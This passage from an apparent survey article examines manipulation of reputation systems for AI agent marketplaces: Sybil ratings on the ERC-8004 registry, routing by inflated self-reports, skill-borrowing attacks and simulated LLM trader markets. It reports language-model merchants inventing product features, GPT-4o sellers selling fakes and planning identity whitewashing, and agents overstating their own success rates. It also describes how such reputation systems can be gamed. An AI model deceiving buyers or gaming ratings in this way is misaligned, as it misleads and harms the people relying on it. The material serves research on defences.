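| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on the remaining agents' scores | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

The last row covers agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings. The flagged ratings raised these agents' scores on Ethereum, as ballot stuffing would, but lowered them on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference to the typical agent on Base. Some of the flagged feedback may therefore have had a purpose other than making particular agents look good.

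Wallets with the same first funder don't necessarily have the same owner. Many people get their first coins from an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency, and an exchange may send coins to thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet. The test would put all of these customers in one group, and it would do the same to the customers of a platform that opens and funds wallets for them.

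Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that are programs rather than ordinary accounts, because these are often shared infrastructure. They don't describe a similar step for exchange wallets, which are usually ordinary accounts. Excluding exchanges would create a different problem, since an attacker could then fund each Sybil with a separate withdrawal.

They also examined how the groups behaved, and in the largest ones they found wallets that reused the same scores and tags across many agents. They describe one case from each blockchain in detail:

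- On Ethereum, nine wallets with the same funder posted 90 ratings of just three agents, and 89% of the ratings were 100.
- On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. Nearly three quarters of the ratings were 70, and 6,295 of them came within 24 hours.
- On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a program. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 then never made another transaction.

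The BNB Smart Chain case strongly supports the results for that blockchain, because the group it identified wrote 77% of all the flagged ratings there. The Ethereum case covers only about 7% of the flagged ratings on that blockchain, so most of the 73.5% figure depends on the funding test. The Base case is the clearest example of coordination, but the main test would have missed this group because it excludes wallets funded by programs. The test can evidently produce both false positives and false negatives. Nobody has measured how often it does, and doing so would require a set of wallets whose owners are known.

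Some of the flagged reviewers on Base may have been paying customers. Of the 770 ratings there with proof of payment, the test flagged 713. The study also found that 669 ratings include the reference number of a real x402 payment. Only 57 of the ratings with proof were not flagged, so at least 612 flagged ratings must include the number of a real payment. All but one of the 669 payments went into the same escrow account, and the ledger doesn't link a deposit to a particular job. The reviewers could be real clients whose wallets a platform funded, or one operator buying from itself. They could also have copied the numbers from other people's payments.

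Even a correctly identified group of wallets may have posted honest ratings. For example, a company might use twenty wallets to test agents automatically. Its ratings, which Bara would call epistemic Sybils, would repeat one opinion, so counting them once would be more accurate than deleting them. The 86.8% of rated agents on Base that lost all their ratings would then have kept at least one opinion each, though a buyer might give it little weight.

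Xiong and colleagues recommend roughly this approach. They propose that the registry group reviewers by funding source or verified identity and limit each group's influence. They would also extend the ban on self-rating to every wallet in the owner's group. If the data includes exchange wallets, this rule would stop honest clients from rating an agent whose owner uses the same exchange.

### Did the ratings change who got work?

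The study shows how to manipulate the ratings and gives good evidence that people mass-produce them. It doesn't show that any buyer hired the wrong agent as a result, a question Xiong and colleagues leave to future research.

Xiong and colleagues found that 81% of rated Ethereum agents with a valid file and a declared service had flagged ratings, the highest share of any group of agents on that blockchain. Where these agents also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised their scores by a median of 15.9 points. These are the agents that a buyer could hire, so the researchers suspect that attackers chose them deliberately.

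The pattern on Base is harder to explain as an attempt to win customers. Of the rated agents with no registration file, 98.5% had received flagged ratings, and a good score does little for an agent that offers nothing. The ledger doesn't show why the ratings were posted, but whoever posted them may have wanted to make a platform look busy or to collect rewards for activity.

It is also unclear how many buyers consult these scores. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that ordinary wallets post most of the ratings, with little sign that agents systematically evaluate one another. Agents can use ordinary wallets too, so this only hints at who writes the ratings. The paper also reports that agents with more blockchain activity tended to have higher adjusted reputation scores. The scores may therefore contain some information, although an operator who fakes activity could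 also fake ratings.

Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on two blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. An agent's score on one was almost unrelated to its score on the other (correlation 0.05). Different tags and scales could partly explain this, but a buyer would still learn almost nothing about an agent's standing on Base from its score on BNB Smart Chain.

A direct test would follow agents that received a burst of flagged ratings and compare their later income with that of similar agents that didn't. This is difficult because payment records don't reliably show which agent a payment was for when several agents share a wallet or the money passes through escrow.

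### The proposers' response and later changes

Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after hearing back. They don't report what the proposers said.

De Rossi and colleagues expected the registry to supply only the raw data and separate services to do the scoring. CryptoSlate reports that the specification warns that summaries are open to Sybil attacks unless the reader filters the reviewers, and that it requires the reader to supply a list of reviewers to include. Someone who averages all the ratings ignores that warning, so attacks on the plain average are not quite attacks on the standard as its designers intended it.

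But the reader needs a source for the list. Xiong and colleagues point out that the expected services for rating the reviewers don't exist yet. A buyer new to the market has no reviewers it trusts, and ERC-8004 has no equivalent of EigenTrust's pre-trusted agents.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that the standard was still only a proposal in October 2026 and puts the number of registered agents at more than 550,000. Some developers have made their own partial fixes. The Nuwa project's modified version of the registry limits ratings to between 0 and 100, and the Helixa service calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the plain average. These changes help only people who use those tools.

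Xiong and colleagues also want the standard to define a test for whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide placeholders and give them no reputation. Requiring a registration file would have excluded the 11,800 rated agents on Base that had none. But that requirement would be easy to get around, since 83% of agents on BNB Smart Chain already have a valid file, mostly copied from a template. The test would have to check that a service works.

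*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition that combines an agent's ratings from several blockchains, lowers scores based on few ratings. An agent with one rating keeps only half its score, and it needs 1,024 ratings to keep the full score. This prevents a single rating of 100 from lifting an unknown agent's score above 90. But 1,024 fake ratings cost $2.76 at Base's median price, while an honest agent has to find 1,024 willing clients.

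The proposal also gives a bonus to agents with ratings on several blockchains, on the theory that a high score is harder to fake on several than on one. Xiong and colleagues warn that if scores carry over, an attacker can manipulate them on the blockchain where that is cheapest and use them on all the others. They recommend fixing each blockchain's ratings before combining them. TAP adds penalties that stay with an agent even after it disconnects the account where it misbehaved, which makes whitewashing harder unless the agent registers again from scratch.

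## Choosing an agent by claimed or borrowed skill

The ERC-8004 ledger records ratings but not whom buyers hired because of them. Other researchers have measured these hiring choices, mostly in simulations where they know each agent's true skill. In these studies, an agent can attack without forging anyone else's ratings, either by overstating its own skill or by earning an honest record at one kind of work and using it to win jobs of another kind.

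Agents can easily overstate their skill because common protocols accept their claims without checking them. Under Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for delegation between agents, each agent publishes a card with its name, a description and a list of skills. Mittal points out that the card has no field for how often the agent succeeds at each skill.

### Routing by self-reported quality

In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) tested what happens when agents supply their own quality scores. The simulation had ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly. The other three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. A router then assigned 100 tasks under each of three rules.

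| Router chooses | Average quality of work | Tasks that went to exaggerators |
|---|---|---|
| The highest claim | 0.55 | 100% |
| At random | 0.68 | 25% |
| The highest true quality | 0.95 | 0% |

The router did worse with information about quality than with none, which Prakash calls the "provenance paradox". This happened because the exaggerating agent it chose was below average. Claims do the most damage when some mediocre agents exaggerate and the good ones don't. If the best agent had exaggerated, the router would have chosen it and lost nothing. If all ten had exaggerated by the same amount, their order would have stayed the same, and if all ten had claimed a perfect score, the router could only have picked at random.

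Prakash repeated the simulation with 36 combinations of settings, varying the share of dishonest agents, the size of their exaggerations and the number of agents. Following the claims was worse than choosing at random in 10 of the 36, mainly where at least 30% of agents were dishonest and exaggerated substantially. The abstract's claim that the paradox "emerges reliably when dishonest delegates are present" is too strong, because at least 10% of agents were dishonest in all 36 combinations.

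A small test with real models gave a similar result. Prakash used Claude Sonnet, the smaller Claude Haiku, and a version of Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences, and gave the restricted version the highest claimed skill. On ten reasoning tasks, choosing agents by claimed skill scored 8.90 out of 10, and choosing at random scored 9.30. But always choosing Sonnet, the best model, also scored 9.30, so the tasks barely distinguished good agents from average ones. Sonnet also judged the answers, including its own.

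The proposed remedy is to label every quality score as the agent's own claim, a measurement from its earlier jobs, a third party's certificate or the result of an outside benchmark. A router can then ignore the agents' own claims. Prakash's simulation doesn't test this remedy, because its "attested" router uses each agent's true quality. The 0.95 is therefore what a router could achieve with perfect information. The simulation leaves out attesters that make mistakes, take bribes or rely on old tests, and Prakash acknowledges that the protocol has no attestation infrastructure yet.

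An experiment in Prakash's earlier paper, *LDP* (2026), suggests how much a false attestation could harm decisions. A language model combined three agents' answers on each of 15 tasks. Its decisions scored 7.85 out of 10 without information about the agents' confidence and 7.65 with accurate information. The score fell to 6.85 when one agent's confidence was inflated to 0.99 and marked as verified. Prakash concludes that protocols need a field for verification. Since the false score was itself marked as verified, such a field is useful only if the buyer can find out who verified the score and how.

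Prakash also proposes delegation contracts, which state the objective, the deadline, the budget and what happens if the agent breaks a limit. In one example, a buyer allows 6,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process and their providers charge for) and the agent uses 8,200. The buyer's software rejects the result but keeps the text, so the buyer can still use it. Such a contract limits the loss from choosing a bad agent but doesn't help the buyer choose a better one. Only the buyer's software checks the limits, so an agent can exceed the budget undetected by misreporting its token use.

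### Overclaiming without lying

An agent can make a false claim without trying to deceive anyone. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. Agents running on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
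|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The model with the highest estimate had the lowest success rate. Kaddour and colleagues didn't use the estimates to assign work, but a buyer who did would have chosen Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 28% for a random choice and 35% for the best model. This is the provenance paradox, even though no agent was dishonest. Asking for estimates before the work began would not have helped, because Gemini's average estimate at that point was 99%.

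Such estimates may be more useful for choosing among tasks than among agents. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident, but that most predicted with better-than-chance accuracy which tasks they would complete. A buyer with a history of an agent's estimates and results could correct for the agent's usual overconfidence, much as TRAVOS corrects a witness's reports, but it could not do this for an agent it has never used.

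### Why reliable agents stop investing

False claims also affect agents that don't make them. Mittal compares this to a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of markets where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones.

Suppose reliable agents succeed 92% of the time, unreliable ones succeed 55% of the time, and the market has equal numbers of each. A buyer who can't tell them apart expects any agent to succeed 73.5% of the time and pays accordingly. An unreliable agent's owner could pay for a better model and more careful testing, but would earn nothing extra because buyers would still expect 73.5%. For the same reason, owners of reliable agents can save money by letting quality slip. As they do, the average falls, buyers pay less, and the market ends up with agents that succeed 55% of the time.

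To stop this, overclaiming has to cost more than it earns. Let g be what an unreliable agent gains when buyers take it for a reliable one, and c the extra cost it must bear to keep up the pretence, for example by cheating on tests or paying penalties. If tests cost reliable agents nothing, the condition is

c > g.

If passing a test costs a reliable agent c_H, the condition becomes c_H ≤ g, so that reliable agents will take the test, and c_H + c > g, so that unreliable agents won't fake it. An owner will then invest in reliability only if doing so costs less than g − c_H, so a test that is expensive for everyone discourages that investment.

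Mittal illustrated this with a simulation averaged over 24 random seeds, using the same success rates of 0.92 and 0.55 and a gain g of 0.37. Half the providers had initially invested in reliability. When buyers accepted claims without checking them, almost no providers were still investing after a few rounds, and reliability fell to 0.55. When c was 1.5 times g, 58% of providers invested, and buyers got a success rate close to 0.92 because they could identify those providers. The change came abruptly at c = g, as the algebra predicts. Mittal chose all the success rates and costs, so the simulation confirms the algebra but can't show how large c or g would be in a real market.

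Mittal also counts the loss of future business as part of c. This can deter an agent that can do good work but is tempted to cut corners, because it would lose a premium it could have kept earning honestly. It doesn't deter an agent that can only do poor work, which would earn the low price from the start if it were honest and so is no worse off when a penalty only returns it to that price. If buyers have a 10% chance of catching it on each job, it collects the high price about ten times first. Deterring it takes a penalty that leaves it poorer than an honest low-quality agent, such as a lost deposit, a payout under a warranty or a ban it can't escape by whitewashing.

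Mittal's typical overclaimer sincerely reports a wrong belief about its own ability, but the condition c > g describes providers that know their true quality and weigh the risk of lying about it. A penalty can't deter an agent that believes its own claim, though it can make the agent unprofitable, which may lead its owner to improve or withdraw it. Testing the agent on a task with a known answer works whether or not the agent believes its claim.

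Even an agent that knows it is making things up may not respond to a penalty unless prompted. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language-model merchants wrote product listings in a competitive market. Even when told to be honest, they invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model. They did this much less when it lost them sales and a note after each fall in their rating prompted them to reconsider their behaviour. Stating the rating rule in their instructions did not produce the same self-correction in their reasoning.

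### How errors add up along a chain

An unreliable agent does more damage when agents pass work on to other agents. If five agents must each do their part correctly, and each independently succeeds 55% of the time, the final result is correct about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Mittal compares this with a chain that stays above 80% by using a "Trust Layer", which combines evidence of skill, tests and reputation with a check at every step.

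The comparison changes two things at once. The agents in the better chain succeed 92% of the time instead of 55%, and the checks catch half of the remaining errors. If r is an agent's success rate and v the share of errors that the check catches, each step succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − r)(1 − v).

The table separates the two effects.

| Agents in the chain | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
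| 55% reliable, no checks | 55% | 17% | 5% |
| 55% reliable, half of errors caught | 78% | 47% | 28% |
| 92% reliable, no checks | 92% | 78% | 66% |
| 92% reliable, half of errors caught | 96% | 88% | 82% |

Better agents account for most of the improvement. With the unreliable agents, the checks would have to catch about 91% of errors to bring a five-step chain to 82%.

The formula also assumes that catching an error fixes it. If the buyer instead sends the work back until it passes the check, and each attempt is independent, the five-step figures become 81% for the good agents and 18% for the poor ones. But an agent that misunderstands a contract clause will probably misunderstand it again, so the buyer may need a different agent for the second attempt.

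### A good record in the wrong skill

A buyer can avoid claims altogether and rely on verified results, but an agent that is good at one task may be poor at another. Xia and Wang therefore study trust that depends on the skill, which they write R(i|k): how much to trust agent i with a task that needs skill k. (TrustFlow also keeps reputation by topic, though it derives it from who sends requests to whom.)

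Separate scores need more evidence. An agent with 60 results spread over 20 skills has only three for each, so Xia and Wang let a score borrow from related skills. Their estimate of agent i's ability at skill k is

R̂(i|k) = Σ_j W_kj n_ij o_ij / Σ_j W_kj n_ij.

- n_ij is the number of tasks that agent i has attempted in skill j, and o_ij is its average result on them, from 0 to 1.
- W_kj is the weight that evidence about skill j gets when the buyer wants skill k. It is 1 for the skill itself and, in their main version, 0.1 for related skills and 0 for unrelated ones.

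Suppose an agent has succeeded in 1 of 2 phone-app tasks and 18 of 20 note-taking tasks. Its phone record alone gives an estimated success rate of 0.5 on phone tasks. If the two skills are related, the 20 note-taking tasks count as two more phone tasks with an average success rate of 0.9, and the estimate rises to 0.7.

Borrowing helps most when agents differ a lot, their skills are related and direct evidence is scarce. In Xia and Wang's simulation of 12 agents and four skills, with one result per agent in each skill, borrowing reduced routing regret (the gap in true ability between the best agent and the chosen one) from 0.176 to 0.107. The advantage disappeared as direct evidence accumulated. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing at a fixed weight made the choices slightly worse.

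Xia and Wang then looked for a benefit in real data from AppWorld, a benchmark in which programs check whether agents have completed tasks in simulated apps. They used the results of 14 agents on 168 tasks in seven apps. The best single agent completed 48.8% of the tasks, and choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 54.2%.

This gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because Xia and Wang appear to have picked the best agent for each app and measured its success on the same tasks. This method ensures that choosing by app never does worse than using one agent throughout, even if the differences between apps are pure luck. Each agent had about 24 results per app, few enough that some agents could have come out best by luck. The gain was larger in subsets with 9 to 12 results per app and almost vanished in a second set of tasks with about 48. Xia and Wang attribute this pattern to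 how closely the skills were related, but chance would produce a similar one. Picking the best agents on half the tasks and scoring them on the other half would help show whether the gain is due to luck.

The case for the attack is stronger, since it follows directly from the formula. An attacker completes B note-taking tasks perfectly and attempts no phone tasks. Its estimated phone ability is then

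(0.1 × B × 1) / (0.1 × B) = 1.

The weight and the number of tasks cancel out, so one note-taking task gives the attacker a perfect phone score. The attacker then outranks an agent that has succeeded in 47 of 50 actual phone tasks. When Xia and Wang added such an attacker to the AppWorld data, routing regret rose from 0 to 0.94, nearly the maximum of 1. The increase was this large because they assumed the attacker couldn't do phone tasks at all, and an attacker with some ability would cause less harm.

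Every message in this attack can be true. The attacker did the note-taking task, a program confirmed the result, and a signature would correctly show that nobody had altered it. The buyer makes the error by following its own rule, which counts success at note-taking as evidence of skill at phone tasks. Xia and Wang sometimes describe the attacker's record as fabricated and sometimes as genuine. The attack works either way, but attestation could stop only the fabricated version.

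Of the four defences Xia and Wang tried, limiting how much evidence an agent could borrow failed because even a small amount was enough to get an attacker chosen. Estimating from the data how closely the skills were related also failed, because agents that were good with notes did tend to be good with phones (correlation 0.86). A detector that looked for agents with a perfect record in the easy skill and no record in the other identified the attackers perfectly, but the router still chose them. That description would also fit an honest newcomer.

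The only defence that worked was a gate that stops an agent from borrowing evidence for a skill until it has attempted a task in that skill. This reduced the attack's regret to zero. The attacker can open the gate by attempting a phone task and failing, but the failure counts against it. After one failure, it needed 64 note-taking tasks to win phone work again. After two or more, it didn't succeed within the 64 tasks that Xia and Wang allowed. The formula implies that 128 would have been enough after two failures, so the number of tasks needed rises in proportion to the number of failures, and a patient attacker can overcome any number of them.

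The gate is much weaker if the attacker's single attempt succeeds, because its direct and borrowed records are then both perfect and its score is 1 again. An agent that succeeds in one phone task out of ten could keep registering new names until its first attempt under one of them succeeded, which would take about ten tries.

The weakness is that one success counts as proof of perfect skill. The beta score avoids this by starting every agent at 0.5. If the borrowed evidence went into a beta score, one note-taking task would raise the attacker's phone score only to 0.52, and the attacker would need more than 80 such tasks to pass an agent with 24 phone tasks and an average result of 0.94. Xia and Wang did not test this change. It would make the attack take much more work without shutting out newcomers who have only related experience, though a determined attacker could still succeed.

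### What this means for a buyer's routing rule

Prakash's router and Xia and Wang's router fail in a similar way because each picks the agent with the highest score, even though some scores are based on good evidence and others on almost none. The least reliable scores are often the most extreme. A buyer can avoid this problem by ranking agents on their results in the skill it needs and lowering the scores of agents with short records. Claims and related experience can still help the buyer decide which unfamiliar agents to try.

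The trial can be a set of tasks whose answers the buyer already knows. Such a test is effective because the chances of success on each task multiply, which is also why long chains fail. An agent that succeeds 55% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting all five tasks right, compared with 66% for one that succeeds 92% of the time. Requiring a perfect result would reject a third of the good agents. If the buyer allows one mistake, 95% of the good agents pass, but so do 26% of the poor ones. More tasks would separate them better but cost more.

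An agent can pass the test and do worse work afterwards, either deliberately or because its owner switched to a cheaper model. Mittal proposes that evidence should expire after a set time and whenever the model changes. But the buyer would have to learn of the change, and an owner cutting costs has little reason to announce it. Mixing occasional test tasks in with real work would catch some of these cases, if the agent can't tell which tasks are tests.

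An agent may not choose the most skilled candidate even when it has good evidence of skill. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, had language-model agents assign the review of a software contract to one of three reviewers, each of which described its own ability. Only the legal reviewer could look up the company policy needed to judge the contract's most serious defect. In 149 of 240 runs, the agents chose another reviewer, usually a generalist. The legal reviewer found the defect in 84% of its reviews and the generalist in 35%.

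Exaggeration doesn't explain these choices. The generalist's average self-rating almost exactly matched its performance when tested alone. The commercial reviewer overrated itself most but got only about 5% of the work. The setup also favoured the generalist, because the review was due in 12 hours and the legal reviewer's instructions led it to estimate several days.

In the standard version of the task, 23 of 30 runs bypassed the legal reviewer. Giving the assigning agent a written registry of verified skills reduced this to 16, and relaxing its deadline reduced it to 6.

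## Simulated markets of language-model traders

A seller can have all the skill it claims and still take a buyer's money and deliver something worse than it promised. Whether it does so depends partly on how much it would lose by cheating under the market's rules. In 2026, several groups studied this by letting language models trade with one another, and one group analyzed the incentives theoretically.

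### Insinuations in a barter market

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a barter market of 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent can make only one of three goods. It loses 1 point for each unit it makes and gains 3 points for each unit it consumes of the other two goods. A fifth of all stock spoils each round, so agents have to keep trading. They can trade and exchange private messages with seven to nine neighbours, and broadcast to everyone. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. Every agent is told that it owes the others nothing and should maximise its own points.

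Each market ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, Ng and Shen added 4 agents that always cheated. They added 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150, bringing the cheats to 16 of 34 agents. They ran the market once under each of eight sets of rules. The table shows the average honest agent's total points.

| Rules | How they work | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both sides hand a trade to a neutral program, neither can cheat. | 1,556 |
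| Network rewiring | Agents see public scores and can replace their neighbours. | 1,352 |
| Governance | A program warns, fines and then suspends agents that behave badly. | 1,288 |
| Messages only | There are no formal rules. | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays its victim 6 points. | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a score that each trade moves a tenth of the way towards 1 (delivered) or 0 (cheated). | 1,105 |
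| Courts | A victim pays 1 point to complain, and a guilty agent pays 5. | 852 |
| Private sanctions | An agent can spend 1 point to cost another agent 3. | 685 |

The public reputation score left honest agents 9% worse off than having no rules. These agents were already behind in the first 50 rounds, so the cheats can't be the whole explanation. Each rule was run only once, so the difference could be chance. Contracts did badly because agents avoided them. The market with contracts had 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with only messages.

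Ng and Shen then tried to break mediation, the best of the eight. They ran the attackers on DeepSeek-V3 and rewrote their instructions six times. Generic lies had little effect because honest agents trusted the public ledger of trades over claims they couldn't verify. In the most damaging version, the attackers sent private messages that cited a real trade and suggested a bad motive for it, such as favouring another partner.

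A ledger can refute a charge only if the charge conflicts with something in the ledger. If agent A delivered what it promised, the record disproves a claim that A cheated. It doesn't disprove a claim that A was saving its better offers for someone else, because offers that A never made leave no entry. A full list of prices could show that another partner got a better rate, but not whether A meant to favour that partner or just had goods about to spoil. A can't clear itself by delivering honestly again, since that fits the accusation equally well. (The claim that Charlie was "behaving suspiciously" on Microsoft's network was hard to refute for the same reason.)

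The trade cited in the message is real and also passes any check, which makes the claim about motive seem more credible. It shouldn't, because anyone can read the ledger and can cite a real trade without knowing the motive behind it.

In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents made 1,367 trades with one another under this attack, 28.5% fewer than the 1,912 they made when the attackers simply cheated. Their points over the whole run, including the 50 rounds before any attacker arrived, were 13% lower. If those 50 rounds went equally well in both runs, the loss over the other 150 was about 17%.

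It is unclear how much of the 13% loss in honest agents' points the insinuations caused. The attackers sent 1,099 of them, but they also made 766 trade offers meant to waste honest agents' goods and attention, and Ng and Shen didn't test either tactic alone. The 13% loss is also the worst result from six versions. The first version *raised* honest agents' points by 14%, which Ng and Shen attribute to the extra trading the attackers brought. Each version was run only once, so chance could account for part of either change.

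Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can weaken mediation but not defeat it, because honest agents' points stayed above zero. This is a low standard, since all eight sets of rules met it against the simple cheats, and only mediation was tested against the cleverer attackers. The better argument for mediation is that the mediator guarantees delivery, so an agent that half believes an insinuation can still trade safely. But a program can guarantee delivery here only because the goods are identical units that it can count. It could not guarantee a translation whose quality the buyer discovers a week later.

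### What sellers said and what they did

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. Sellers choose what quality to make and what quality to advertise. Buyers see the advertised quality, a fixed price and the seller's count of good and bad ratings, and learn the true quality after they pay. Each market lasted ten rounds, and Lei and colleagues ran each condition five times.

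| Product | Seller's profit per unit | Buyer's gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, sold as high | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, sold as low | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, sold as high | $6 | −$4 |

In every round, Lei and colleagues also interviewed each seller about ways of exploiting the rating system, most of them taken from Kerr and Cohen's attacks. The seller had to pick an honest or a dishonest option, and the interview did not enter its memory. The researchers report that all sellers planned to cheat at the end of the game, and that 63.4% of responses showed a plan to return under a new identity.

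"Planned" is too strong a word for these answers. The first question asked the seller to imagine that this was the final round and that the market would then delete its reputation. The second told the seller that its own past fraud had earned it many bad reviews, whether or not this was true, and offered it a clean record. The 63.4% is also a share of answers, not of sellers, since each seller answered ten times per run. The results show what GPT-4o chooses when the question supplies the motive and the opportunity. (Another question asked whether sellers would cut their prices to build a reputation, although the platform set all the prices.)

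Sellers took a new identity an average of 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. Of the units they listed, 26% were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality. Under the same ratings-only rules, that share was only 13% in the runs that Lei and colleagues later compared with warranties, and they don't explain the difference.

In those later runs, the ten sellers together made only about 10 to 13 low-quality units per round from the second round to the last, out of a possible 90, and labelled some of them honestly. Although sellers knew which round was the last, most evidently did not switch their whole production to fakes at the end, whatever they had said in the interviews.

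This restraint is surprising because a bad rating never lost a seller any business. Buyers had more than enough money for everything on sale and bought every unit. With a budget of $18 per round, a seller could earn $54 from nine fakes or $16 from four honest high-quality units. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that constant cheating was the most profitable strategy. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how well ratings deter cheating when buyers have to choose among sellers.

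### Adding warranties

In a second version of the market, a seller could back a claim of high quality with an $8 stake. A buyer who received a low-quality product could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the stake. A cheat who loses a challenge makes 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2 on the sale. If buyers challenge a share p of fakes, the expected profit on a fake is 6 − 8p, which is less than the honest $4 when

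p > 1/4.

This threshold compares one fake with one honest unit, but a seller can make nine fakes for about the cost of four honest units. If stakes don't use up the production budget, cheating earns less than honest selling only when 9(6 − 8p) < 16, or p > 0.53, so buyers would have to challenge more than half of the fakes. They have good reason to, since each successful challenge earns them $7 after the fee.

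| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 357 | 462 |
| Fakes sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Under the warranty rules, fakes fell from 13% of sales to 3%, and both buyers and sellers earned more. But penalty payments seem to have played no part. Lei and colleagues report that sellers earned $84 per run from fakes under these rules, which is exactly 14 fakes at the full $6 each. Either no cheated buyer ever collected a stake, or the totals leave those payments out. If nobody collected, the warranties worked through what sellers expected, and the sellers' instructions did explain the penalty with worked examples.

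Warranties were also voluntary, so a cheat could avoid the risk by not offering one. This didn't hurt its sales, because everything in this market sold, though buyers would normally suspect a claim with no warranty behind it.

Another set of runs makes it harder to say how much the warranties achieved. Lei and colleagues sent the sellers messages about rising fees, a price war or an urgent debt, expecting that financial pressure might encourage fraud. With ratings alone, sellers under pressure sold 7 to 10 fakes per run, fewer than the 14 they had sold with warranties and no pressure. Sellers in these runs could also message one another, which may have affected the results. Adding warranties reduced the number of fakes to 0 under rising fees and 1 under debt, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 in the price war. According to Lei and colleagues, an earlier experiment with human buyers and language-model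 sellers also found less cheating with warranties. Although the two studies share an author, the earlier result gives some support to the direction of the effect, more than to its size.

### A penalty set from complaints

A warranty is useful only if someone can verify what the buyer received. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang and colleagues consider a platform that can't check whether a product is waterproof or organic. Its only evidence is complaints, which are imperfect because some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

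Language-model buyers preferred listings with features that the language-model merchants had invented. When two listings for the same product differed only in one invented feature, Gemma-3-27B chose the false listing 80% of the time. The other three models, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, chose it at least 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues propose a penalty called CARP. After each round, a seller's reputation recovers slightly and then falls by

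P = c(1 + λr) max(0, D − τ).

- D is the share of the seller's customers who complained.
- τ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives.
- r is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1.
- λ determines how much harsher the penalty is for sellers with good reputations.
- c sets the overall strength of the penalty.

The platform can estimate τ without knowing who is lying. If enough sellers are honest, their complaint rates will cluster near the rate of mistaken complaints, and liars' rates will be higher. The platform therefore takes a complaint rate near the bottom of the range and adds a margin to get τ. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake and τ was about 7.5%.

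The platform can't estimate λ this way. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so the same lie draws fewer complaints when r is high, and the penalty per complaint has to rise to compensate. Their assumptions about this effect give a λ of about 3.6, but a real platform would need audits to find the right value.

Suppose the platform penalizes a seller only when more than 7.5% of customers complain, and 12.5% do. The excess is 5 percentage points, so a seller with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.05 × 2.8c = 0.14c, and a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.05 × 4.6c = 0.23c. If only 5% complain, neither seller loses anything because the rate is below the threshold.

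Yang and colleagues compared CARP with five other penalties in markets of 30 merchants, using the four models and 30 random draws of the market. They scored each penalty by the share of buyers misled plus the share of sales that honest sellers lost, and CARP had the best score with every model. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, 96% under the beta score and 91% under a flat penalty. Without the forgiven complaint rate, they kept only 89% of their sales under CARP.

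The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing liars' sales. On its own, it barely changed how much the merchants lied, even though they could see their reputations and sales. They lied less when the added note prompted them to reconsider after a fall. With a version of the note that stayed in place after the first fall, invented features dropped by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open-weight models, and by 17 and 34 in the two closed ones. A neutral note at the same moments had no such effect. But the note has to go into the merchant's own instructions, and an owner who profits from the lies has little reason to add it.

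A seller could also try to lie just enough to stay below τ. Yang and colleagues calculated that a seller who did this perfectly would mislead 2.3% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. When they told language models acting as merchants to try this, the models failed. They invented 47% to 77% of the claims they added, and their reputations collapsed.

The simulation leaves out bad-mouthing, because its false complaints are all honest mistakes. Suppose an honest seller has 200 customers and 10 of them complain by mistake. The platform forgives this seller 15 complaints, so an attacker can add five without doing any harm, but the sixth brings a penalty. For a seller with 20 customers and one mistaken complaint, the attacker's first complaint already brings a penalty. The factor 1 + λr, which catches trusted liars, also makes trusted honest sellers better targets,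 because each complaint above the limit brings them a penalty up to 4.6 times as large as for a seller with no reputation.

### When a good name is worth abandoning

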